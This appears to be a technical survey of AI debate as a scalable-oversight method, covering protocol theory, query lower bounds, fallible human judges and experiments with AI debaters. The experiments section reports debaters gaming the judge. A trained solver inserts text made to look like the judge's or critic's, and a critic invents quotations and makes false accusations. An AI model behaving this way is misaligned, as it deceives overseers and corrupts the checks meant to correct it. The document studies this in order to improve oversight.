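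5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debaters return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. At a leaf, a person's answer takes the place of the random draw. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the material for the person to judge, so she can't tailor it to the branch.

With k levels left, Alice's reward is s(v − p)/ρᵏ, and Bob loses whatever she gains. Here p is Bob's earlier probability, v is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and s is 1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The designers fix ρ in advance, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Alice also receives 1/ρ^(d+1) at the start if a random draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer.

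### Why an obfuscated argument stops paying

Suppose a claim holds only if all ten of its sub-claims do. One of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He then reports that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every combination of truth values he considers possible makes the claim false, which is consistent with his probability of 0, so Alice gains nothing from that round.

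Bob assigns each sub-claim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about some sub-claim, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

Bob's best probabilities are not always so obvious, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable ones exist for any fixed strategy of Alice's. They start with a Bob who gives every combination the same probability. If Alice could, on average, tell his probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to remove that advantage, and repeat. After a number of adjustments proportional to 2^q/δ², her advantage is at most δ. The final Bob makes the same adjustments by consulting Alice's strategy, so the computation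 he needs is limited relative to hers.

Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because each adjustment depends on the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to compute. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find him another way.

He may also be very large. The bound on his size is O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where η is the average reward Alice can still gain beyond what her correct answers earn. The factor 2^(3q) is about 33,000 for q = 5, a billion for q = 10 and 10⁸⁹ for q = 99, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues usually treat q as a constant. The value of η must also be small compared with an honest Alice's reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and d = 5, setting η to 1% of that reward makes 1/η² about 170 billion. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists finding protocols that need less computing power as an open problem.

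### The stability condition

An honest Alice must be able to profit when Bob's estimates are wrong, but some arguments don't allow this. Suppose a claim is true only if all 99 of its sub-claims are, the sub-claims are leaves, and all of them are true. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and then reports that exactly one sub-claim is false. His estimate for each sub-claim is off by only 1/99, so Alice gains about 0.01 at the leaf. With ρ = 4 and d = 1, she would have received 1/16, or about 0.06, from an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying.

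Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out for honest arguments by requiring stability. Let z be the true answers to the sub-claims and M the agreed rule. The rule is ρ-stable at z if, for every ε and every random set of answers z′ in which each answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

The errors may depend on each other in any way. When all 99 sub-claims must hold, ρ must be 99, because Bob can make the claim false for certain with an error of 1/99 on each sub-claim. Under a majority rule with 66 true sub-claims, he must make at least 17 of them false. Even if he spreads this evenly over the 66, his error on each is 17/66, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

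Suppose Bob tells the same lie about this majority claim, again with ρ = 4 and d = 1. If he gives honest probabilities for the studies, the draw comes out as yes although he predicted no, and Alice gains 1/4. If he stays consistent by reporting that 17 of the 66 studies are unsound, she gains 17/66, or about 0.26, when a person judges one of them. Either way, she gains at least four times the 1/16 he would have lost by being honest.

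The general proof adds up these gains. Let e_(k+1) be Bob's error on the current claim, with k levels left, and let e_k be his largest error on its sub-claims. Stability means that errors on the sub-claims can account for at most ρe_k of the error on the claim, so Alice gains at least (e_(k+1) − ρe_k)/ρᵏ in that round. She always picks the sub-claim with the largest error, and at the leaf she gains e₁. Most terms cancel, leaving a total of e_(d+1)/ρᵈ. Bob saved e_(d+1)/ρ^(d+1) by lying at the start, which is less than Alice's total if ρ is above 1.

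The definition of stability has changed since 2025. An earlier version limited changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of one answer given others), which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

### Choosing a sub-claim by its weight

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob no longer estimates whether anything is true. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false, and the labels must give her answer under the agreed rule. Bob then measures how easily errors in the labels could overturn that answer. If this measure exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues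 there. At the leaf, Alice wins if her label matches the person's judgement.

The measure is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from research on how many input bits an algorithm must read. A block is a set of sub-claims, and it is sensitive if changing all the labels in it, and no others, would change the conclusion. The measure ρ is the largest total weight that one can place on the sensitive blocks without any sub-claim carrying more than 1:

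maximize Σ_B w_B, with every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, Σ_(B containing i) w_B ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and the limits are sums of the variables with fixed coefficients. Every linear program has a partner called its dual. Here the dual puts weights on the sub-claims instead of the blocks and makes their total as small as possible:

minimize Σ_i t_i, with every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, Σ_(i in B) t_i ≥ 1.

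No permitted total in the first program can exceed a permitted total in the dual. Since each sensitive block has a t-weight of at least 1, Σ_B w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B Σ_(i in B) t_i = Σ_i t_i Σ_(B containing i) w_B ≤ Σ_i t_i. If a permitted total in the first program equals one in the dual, both are therefore optimal. A standard theorem guarantees that the best totals are equal.

Suppose a majority rule combines 99 sub-claims, of which 66 are labelled true. A sensitive block must contain at least 17 of these 66, so giving each of them a weight of t = 1/17 satisfies the dual, with a total of 66/17. In the first program, spreading a total weight of 66/17 evenly over all sets of 17 of these sub-claims puts exactly 1 on each sub-claim. The totals match, so ρ = 66/17.

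| Rule for 99 sub-claims | Alice's labels | Smallest change that overturns her answer | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 66 true | Any 17 of the 66 | About 3.9 | About 880 |
| Majority | 50 true | Any one of the 50 | 50 | About 310 million |
| All must hold | 99 true | Any one of the 99 | 99 | About 9.5 billion |
| All must hold | 98 true, 1 false | The one labelled false | 1 | 1 |

Stability is the same condition in another form. If the errors are exactly the block B with probability εw_B, then each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε Σ_B w_B. The maximum of this last probability is ρε, the limit in the definition of stability.

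Bob questions sub-claim i with probability t_i/Σt, where the t_i are the best dual weights, which need not be equal. Suppose a result holds if the data are genuine and at least five of nine tests support it, and Alice labels all ten sub-claims true. Either false data or any five false tests would overturn her answer. The best dual weights are 1 for the data and 1/5 for each test, which add up to 2.8, so Bob questions the data about 36% of the time and each test about 7% of the time.

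### The probability of catching a false answer

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's answer is false, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), however she plays. At a level where her answer to the current claim is wrong, let B be the set of sub-claims she has labelled wrongly. Correcting the labels in B makes all the sub-claim answers true, which gives the true answer to the claim. That differs from Alice's answer, so B is a sensitive block.

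So the sub-claims in B have a total dual weight of at least 1. The weight of all the sub-claims is at most ρ, or Alice would already have lost. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

The debate then continues with another claim that Alice has answered wrongly. She may adapt her next split to everything that has happened so far, but the argument applies to any split. Over d levels, the probability that Bob picks a claim Alice has answered wrongly at every level, or that Alice breaks a rule along the way, is at least (1/ρ)ᵈ. If Bob reaches the leaf this way, the person's judgement contradicts Alice's label.

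With a limit of ρ = 4 and five levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. An honest Alice with suitable splits wins every time, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. About 2,360 debates give a 90% chance of catching a false answer. Each debate ends with one question to a person, so this takes about 2,360 human judgements, compared with 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) leaves in the full tree.

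Without the weights, all 99 papers at each level would be equally likely to come up, and Bob would waste a third of his choices on papers that Alice doesn't count in her favour. In the case with 66 labelled true, his chance over five levels would fall from about 1 in 880 to 1 in 6,700.

An honest Alice has to label 99 sub-claims at each of five levels, or 495 in total. This takes little effort only if she can label each one without working through everything beneath it. Symmetry makes Bob's calculation easy for a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule his dual program can have up to 2^q − 1 conditions.

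### Averages, leaders and dominant strategies

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over questions. If Alice and Bob reach equilibrium and the other conditions hold, Alice answers a randomly drawn question correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. For ε = 1%, she could still answer almost 50 questions out of 1,000 wrongly, and they could be the same ones each time. Li and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee, which holds for each question separately. If Alice is wrong about a question, Bob has at least a ρ^(−d) chance of catching her.

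The protocols also rely on different kinds of equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, anticipating that a follower will see it and give the best reply. Alice is the leader in prover-estimator debate because Bob's strategy in the proof is built around hers. He has to adapt when she changes her strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice.

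Li and colleagues describe honest play in their protocol as a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the opponent does. This is true for Alice when she has the right answer and a suitable split, since she then always wins. It is only approximately true for Bob. In a single debate, if Bob knew which leaf was false, he would do better to go straight to it than to choose at random. Over enough repeated debates, choosing at random wins nearly every time, so he could gain little by doing anything else.

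| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob must work out | How likely each combination of answers is | How much each answer matters to the conclusion |
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random with calculated weights |
| When Alice's split is too sensitive | Even an honest Alice may earn too little | Alice loses immediately |
| Which questions the guarantee covers | Questions on average | Every question |
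| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | Dominant strategy |

### Why no search can be much cheaper

Li and colleagues also prove that such a search can't use many fewer queries. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker who sees the whole tree of claims, may talk to Alice, and can ask the oracle about any leaf. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker errs with probability at most e < ½, the checker needs at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ queries. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and a 10% error, that is about 820.

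The proof constructs two oracles that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the checker makes at most m queries to the first oracle. The whole tree is a function of its leaves, and Li and colleagues show that this function's sensitivity is at least ρᵈ. If we choose a sensitive block of leaves at random, with probability proportional to the best weights w_B, each leaf is in the block with probability at most 1/ρᵈ. The chosen block therefore contains at most m/ρᵈ of the checker's queries on average, so some block contains at most that many.

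Changing the oracle's answers in that block changes the correct conclusion, but the checker can detect this only by asking about a leaf inside the block, which happens with probability at most m/ρᵈ. For the checker to be right with probability 1 − e in both cases, its acceptance probabilities must differ by at least 1 − 2e. So m must be at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ.

The proof assumes that each leaf requires a different question to the oracle. If all 99 sub-claims required the same question, one answer would settle them. The proof also assumes that the checker learns about the oracle only by asking it. Bob's own queries count toward the total, so the theorem is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks one question but the debaters may have to work through every leaf.

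### When every step must hold

A chain of 1,024 steps that must all hold has a sensitivity of 1,024, however Alice groups the steps. She can split each claim into two over ten levels, into four over five levels, or into 1,024 at a single level, and ρᵈ is the same. A checker who can learn about a step only by asking the oracle, and who accepts a 10% error, needs about 820 queries, which is only about a fifth fewer than checking every step.

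If Bob already knows that the step from 699 to 700 is false, he can lead the judge there in ten rounds or name it in a written record, and the judge needs only one query. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which counts the queries needed to find the false step. In the ledger, Bob finds it by redoing the additions.

The last row of the earlier table shows why pointing to an error requires so little checking. If someone claims that a chain fails and labels one step false, that claim has a sensitivity of 1, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking that step. To defend the claim that all 99 steps hold, Alice must vouch for every one of them.

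Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could beat the lower bound by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. In their own protocol, Bob uses only the structure of her argument. They also ask whether a protocol could beat the bound by not treating human judgement as a black box.

### Opening the black box

A result relativizes if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle's answers are. The debate theorem for PSPACE relativizes, but the single-prover theorem IP = PSPACE does not. The single-prover proof replaces "x AND y" with the product xy, which also makes sense for numbers other than 0 and 1. The judge then tests the prover's claims at random numbers. If the computation includes questions to a person, the judge might need the answer to a question whose first bit is 3, and no such question exists.

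Chen and colleagues cite the view of AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This is a reasonable rule of thumb when the judge is a person, because nobody can write out a person's judgement as a formula. It is less convincing if a program can check the steps.

The restriction severely limits what a single prover can do. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. The proof uses a random oracle, which gives a random but fixed answer to each question. The result holds even if the prover and the judge exchange messages and the prover has limited computing power.

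The difficulty is again that the claim is true only if every part of it is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the computation behind the proof as a huge table of random bits, in which a prover claims that one row of m bits contains only zeros. If the prover lies about a single bit in the row, a judge who doesn't ask about that bit can't detect the lie.

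Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting either the computation or the oracle. In their cryptographic protocol for robust computations, Alice lists all the oracle questions and answers in her run and commits to the list with a hash tree before the judge picks his random sample. She also gives a short proof that a list matching the hash leads to her result.

This robustness resembles low sensitivity but treats all answers alike. In the majority vote with 66 of 99 papers, any 16 answers can change without affecting the result, so the tolerated share of wrong answers is 16/99. Weighting all 99 papers equally then bounds the sensitivity by 99/16, or about 6.2, while its true value is 3.9. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the two frameworks as incomparable. Chen and colleagues need an explicit circuit for the whole computation at the start, while Alice can split claims during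 the debate.

Their other protocol needs only one oracle query, even if every answer matters. It assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Alice commits to a polynomial G that passes through all her questions and a polynomial F that passes through the answers. The judge picks a random point u and asks the oracle whether its value at G(u) is F(u). As in Kol and Raz's protocol, a check at one random point almost always exposes an error.

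The oracle must then answer at points that don't correspond to any real question. A database can do this after a suitable mathematical extension, but a person can't. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

Chiesa and colleagues propose a different change, in which the oracle digitally signs each answer. Nobody can produce such a signature without the secret key, so Alice can prove that every answer in her run is genuine. The judge doesn't have to ask any of the questions again, and he needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation, but he must trust whoever holds the key. This could work well for a database, where trusted hardware can sign millions of answers. It is harder to apply to human judgements. An AI debater normally predicts these, but with signatures a person would have to make and sign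 every judgement that Alice uses.

### Do sensitive arguments deserve suspicion?

Li and colleagues consider it natural to reject highly sensitive arguments, which a change in any single piece of evidence could overturn. They think one should be very suspicious of such an argument if each piece rests on fuzzy human judgement. This makes sense when judgements are unreliable, because small doubts about many steps add up, as in the earlier example with 30 claims.

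Mathematical proofs are just as sensitive. A proof with 99 lines has a sensitivity of 99, so a protocol with a limit of 4 rejects it even if every line is correct. But people rightly trust many such proofs. By the definition of stability, the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most ρε, so the reliability of each step matters as much as the sensitivity. If each line has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong. The same bound is 19% for the majority vote with 66 of 99 papers and a 5% error rate per paper, although that argument is only about 1/25 as sensitive.

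Alice can't solve this by offering several proofs of the same theorem. Suppose she gives three separate proofs of 33 lines each, any one of which is enough. Her conclusion fails only if every proof contains an error. But the sensitivity is still 33, because a weight of 1 on every line of one proof satisfies the dual program with a total of 33, and 33 separate blocks, each containing one line from each proof, reach the same total.

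Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical sub-claims as formal proofs in Lean, which a computer can check line by line, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. The lower bound does not apply to the formal proofs, because their steps are no longer queries to a black box. Checking every step also takes no human time.

Some fragile arguments can also be made more robust. In an example from the same paper, Alice has changed a large program. She gives Bob many reliable tests instead of asking him to trust every line, so the case for her code remains good even if he doubts any one test.

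The contract from the previous section is harder to fit into either group. It is as fragile as a proof, but Lean cannot express a lawyer's judgement of a passage.

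## Fallible judges and experiments with real debaters

Narrowing a dispute to one step makes the whole verdict depend on that step, and a dishonest debater can influence which step it is. Suppose a debate narrows a 1,024-step computation to one step, which a person then judges. If he would misjudge ten of the 1,024 steps, he would be wrong about 1% of the time on a step chosen at random. But Alice, the dishonest debater, can put her only false step at one of those ten places. Bob, her honest opponent, repeatedly halves the computation until he reaches the false step, then loses because the judge accepts it.

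A dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. When every step is correct, he can choose either half in every round, so he can lead the judge to any step and needs only one correct step that the judge will reject.

Both tactics work only if the judge's errors are systematic, meaning that he makes the same error every time a given step comes up. If he erred at random 1% of the time, a cheat would gain nothing by choosing one step over another, and a majority vote of three such judges would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a misconception that all three judges share.

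Longer computations also give a dishonest debater more steps to choose from. The next table assumes that each step has an independent 1% chance of being one that the judge gets wrong.

| Steps in the computation | Chance of a mistake on a random step | Chance that there is at least one step the judge gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 1% | More than 99.99% |

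Debaters may learn to find these steps even if nobody intends them to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. Training discourages the mistakes that human reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Debate theory usually assumes that a full check by people would give a safe answer. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers this a strong assumption, since people may answer some questions wrongly every time. He instead assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

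Irving's protocol lets Bob overrule some human answers. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions for rejection. If a person is asked a marked question during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any other. An honest Bob can mark the questions that people get wrong, which stops Alice from exploiting those mistakes. But a dishonest Bob can falsify good answers, so an honest Alice needs an argument that still holds when he does. Irving concludes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument robust to errors in a share ε of the answers.

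The result depends heavily on which questions count towards that share. In the earlier majority vote, 66 of 99 papers support a claim, so Bob must change 17 answers to overturn it. If ε is 10% and only these 99 questions count, he can change nine, and Alice wins. If the count covers 10,000 questions on many subjects, he can change 1,000, including all 99 of these.

Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on the post, using the example of a debate about whether a particular program ever stops. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the questions about all programs, so Bob could reject all of the relevant ones.

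Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that trained debaters ask. People might be wrong on only 1% of normal questions, but the debaters could steer almost every debate into that 1%. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people rarely get those questions wrong.

It is also unclear how to choose ε when nobody has correct answers to compare with the human ones. In reply to Wei Dai, Irving suggested that larger teams with more expertise and time could recheck some of the answers, or that developers could raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The second method would show how much protection developers can get while keeping the protocol useful, but not whether it is enough. Another commenter pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or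 manipulated, which a single error rate doesn't capture.

A classifier for every possible question would be too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, instead. As in cross-examination, each question goes to a fresh copy, which here says whether to reject it. A random sample of questions shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which answers to reject anywhere in the argument, which could be very hard. The post reports no experiments with the protocol.

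### Verdicts with human and model debaters

In their 2019 experiments with human debaters, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to answer physics questions correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Evasion, ambiguous claims and obfuscated arguments made this harder. The trials tested the judges' final verdicts, but the researchers published no success rate to compare with their target.

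Most recent experiments use AI models in every role. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model answers a question, a second copy of it acts as a critic that may agree with the answer, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. For comparison, the strong model also defends its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, for which the researchers could check every verdict automatically.

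Their score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns below show how often the judge had checked the answer for itself, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
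|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. The critics in those pairs were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the critics in the last two pairs had no clear advantage. This difference may explain why debate helped in some pairs and not others, but with only five pairs the explanation is tentative. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt.

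Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals did not measurably change the scores in the three successful pairs, and 94–99% of individual verdicts stayed the same.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure from this study. In the success, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected a request only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2n − 1 and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5 (3 + 1 + 1, from a root with two children). The judge had approved the program when it worked without the critic and tested only the examples provided, but it rejected the program after checking the critic's case.

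In the failed debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge answered that the program had a special rule for n = 0, but it had no such rule. The theorems assume that the judge can reliably make this final check once the critic has pointed to the error.

The scores in this study measure only the final verdict. A critic could earn a good score by rejecting a wrong answer, even if it blamed the wrong line of code.

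### Training debaters to win

Training gives debaters many chances to discover a judge's weaknesses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the early result that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. The debaters argued about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and the experiment again tested the judge's final verdict.

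In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) later trained a stronger model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition mathematics. The model played both debaters. Alice wrote a solution and Bob criticized it. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

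Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), so her reward kept rising while her answers became less accurate. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of her solutions contained text written to look as if it came from the judge or Bob. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her best accuracy on new questions was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when she trained with an answer key. Adding Bob therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and with the key. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain in best accuracy, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

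But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues limited him to between 50 and 150 words. This made the debates balanced again but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Although the initial prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, he rarely did so by the end of training.

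A weaker judge made these problems worse. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply raised accuracy almost to the normal judge's level. Replies didn't help the normal judge, which agrees with the finding about rebuttals in the study of code and logic. Replies may therefore matter mainly when the judge can't check the first criticism without help.

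In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob the correct verdicts during training. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

In these results too, the judge decides only whether Alice's final answer is right. Even if Bob finds a false step, the answer could still be right, so the judge may have to work it out again. Elasky and colleagues had the same problem in trial debates on mathematics, where models reached correct answers through nonsensical steps.

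According to Kenton and colleagues, a concurrent 2026 study by Wells and colleagues found that debate training made solutions more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. Both can happen because Alice has a reason to improve as long as correct solutions win somewhat more often than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics questions and limited how long the models could reason. Kenton and colleagues saw similar behaviour from the critic before they added word limits, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to about whether debate reduces reward hacking. In both studies, higher accuracy is weak evidence that the criticisms are honest.

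Prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates the probability of each of Alice's sub-claims, did worse in its first test. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on questions about long passages. Larger models replaced the human judge at the end of each debate. Guan and Hou updated Bob after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth, following the advice of the protocol's designers.

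Neither model learned much. In the main experiment, with the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and Alice hardly behaved differently from the original model. In a sample debate, her sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 50% even though he could read the passage. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days.

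Guan and Hou's evidence is too limited to show that the failure comes from a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through ordinary training, and is not just a matter of scale. They list small models and shallow arguments among their limitations. They also trained Bob directly to give accurate probabilities, whereas in the theory he plays to minimize Alice's reward. The experiment tested only whether the debaters learned to play at all, not whether they could locate a false step or whether the protocol protects against obfuscated arguments.

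### Finding the first false step

Tests of mathematical reasoning come closer to Bob's task in bisection. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a model reads a step-by-step solution and either names the earliest error or reports that there is none. Later steps don't count, because a step can follow correctly from a wrong one, as Alice's state 900 does in the ledger.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version made from recent mathematics competitions. Three leading models of the time wrote 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps. The researchers then tested 29 models on the marked solutions. The scores below combine accuracy on sound and flawed solutions, so a model must do well on both to score well.

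| Model | Is the whole solution sound? | Where is the first error? (asked directly) | Where is the first error? (after marking every step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |

All four models were better at noticing that a solution was flawed than at finding the first flaw. In a debate, Bob could likewise know that Alice is wrong but not which half to challenge. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

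Easier tests can make a checker look much more capable than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to check mathematical steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the new test. The weaker checkers failed mostly because they accepted nearly every step.

Pandit and colleagues also compared two ways of using more computing power. Letting gpt-oss-20B reason for longer raised its score for marking steps from 59.7 to 70.9, while taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick attempts hardly helped. They suggest that checking a proof requires working carefully through the steps in order. The result fits the earlier point about systematic errors, since a vote can't correct a mistake that most attempts share.

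AI systems that use tools, such as web search, show a similar pattern. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best model judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but was right about the first error only 65.8% of the time, possibly because an early mistake causes later ones, making it easier to see that something has gone wrong than to find where it started.

Even a model that names the right step may not understand the error. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a model correctly identified the second step of a solution about handshakes as wrong, then gave 22 as the corrected answer when the true answer was 12. Naming the step is enough for the ledger, where the judge can redo the addition, but in a difficult proof the judge may also need a correct explanation of the error.

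Debate depends on it being easier to check a proposed error than to search for one, and there is some evidence that it is. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides the work between a component that proposes errors and another that checks each proposal. Its findings suggest that judging one specific objection is easier than judging a whole solution.

### How accuracy and cost change with length

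Solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps, so we can learn little from them about computations with thousands of steps. Pandit and colleagues found that errors tend to appear after the first few steps, but they do not report how a checker's accuracy changes with the length of a solution. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that checkers that give one verdict on a whole chain show their limits more clearly when the chain is long. It also says that even strong checkers have difficulty finding the earliest error.

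Length should matter because each additional judgment is another chance to err. Suppose a checker reads the ledger from the beginning and judges each step correctly with probability 99%, independently of the others. To identify the false step at row 700, it must be right 700 times in a row, which happens about 0.09% of the time. If Bob can judge each midpoint with the same accuracy, he succeeds in about 90% of debates because he makes only ten decisions. But deciding whether a midpoint is right usually requires running the computation up to that point, so 99% accuracy is much harder to achieve on a midpoint than on a single step.

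*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) comes closest to measuring how the work of checking grows as proofs get longer. It divides proofs into blocks and checks them separately. The amount of text in each check did not grow with proof length. The total amount of text still grows if every block needs a check, since a proof twice as long has about twice as many blocks of the same size.

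None of these experiments measures how the number of judge queries grows with the length of a computation, whether a query is a bit the judge reads or a question put to a person. The studies with debaters use a fixed number of messages or a limited depth, and the tests of first-error detection involve no debate. To test the logarithmic bound, researchers would have to run debates on computations of increasing length, with a known false step in each, and record how much the judge reads and how often the verdict is right.
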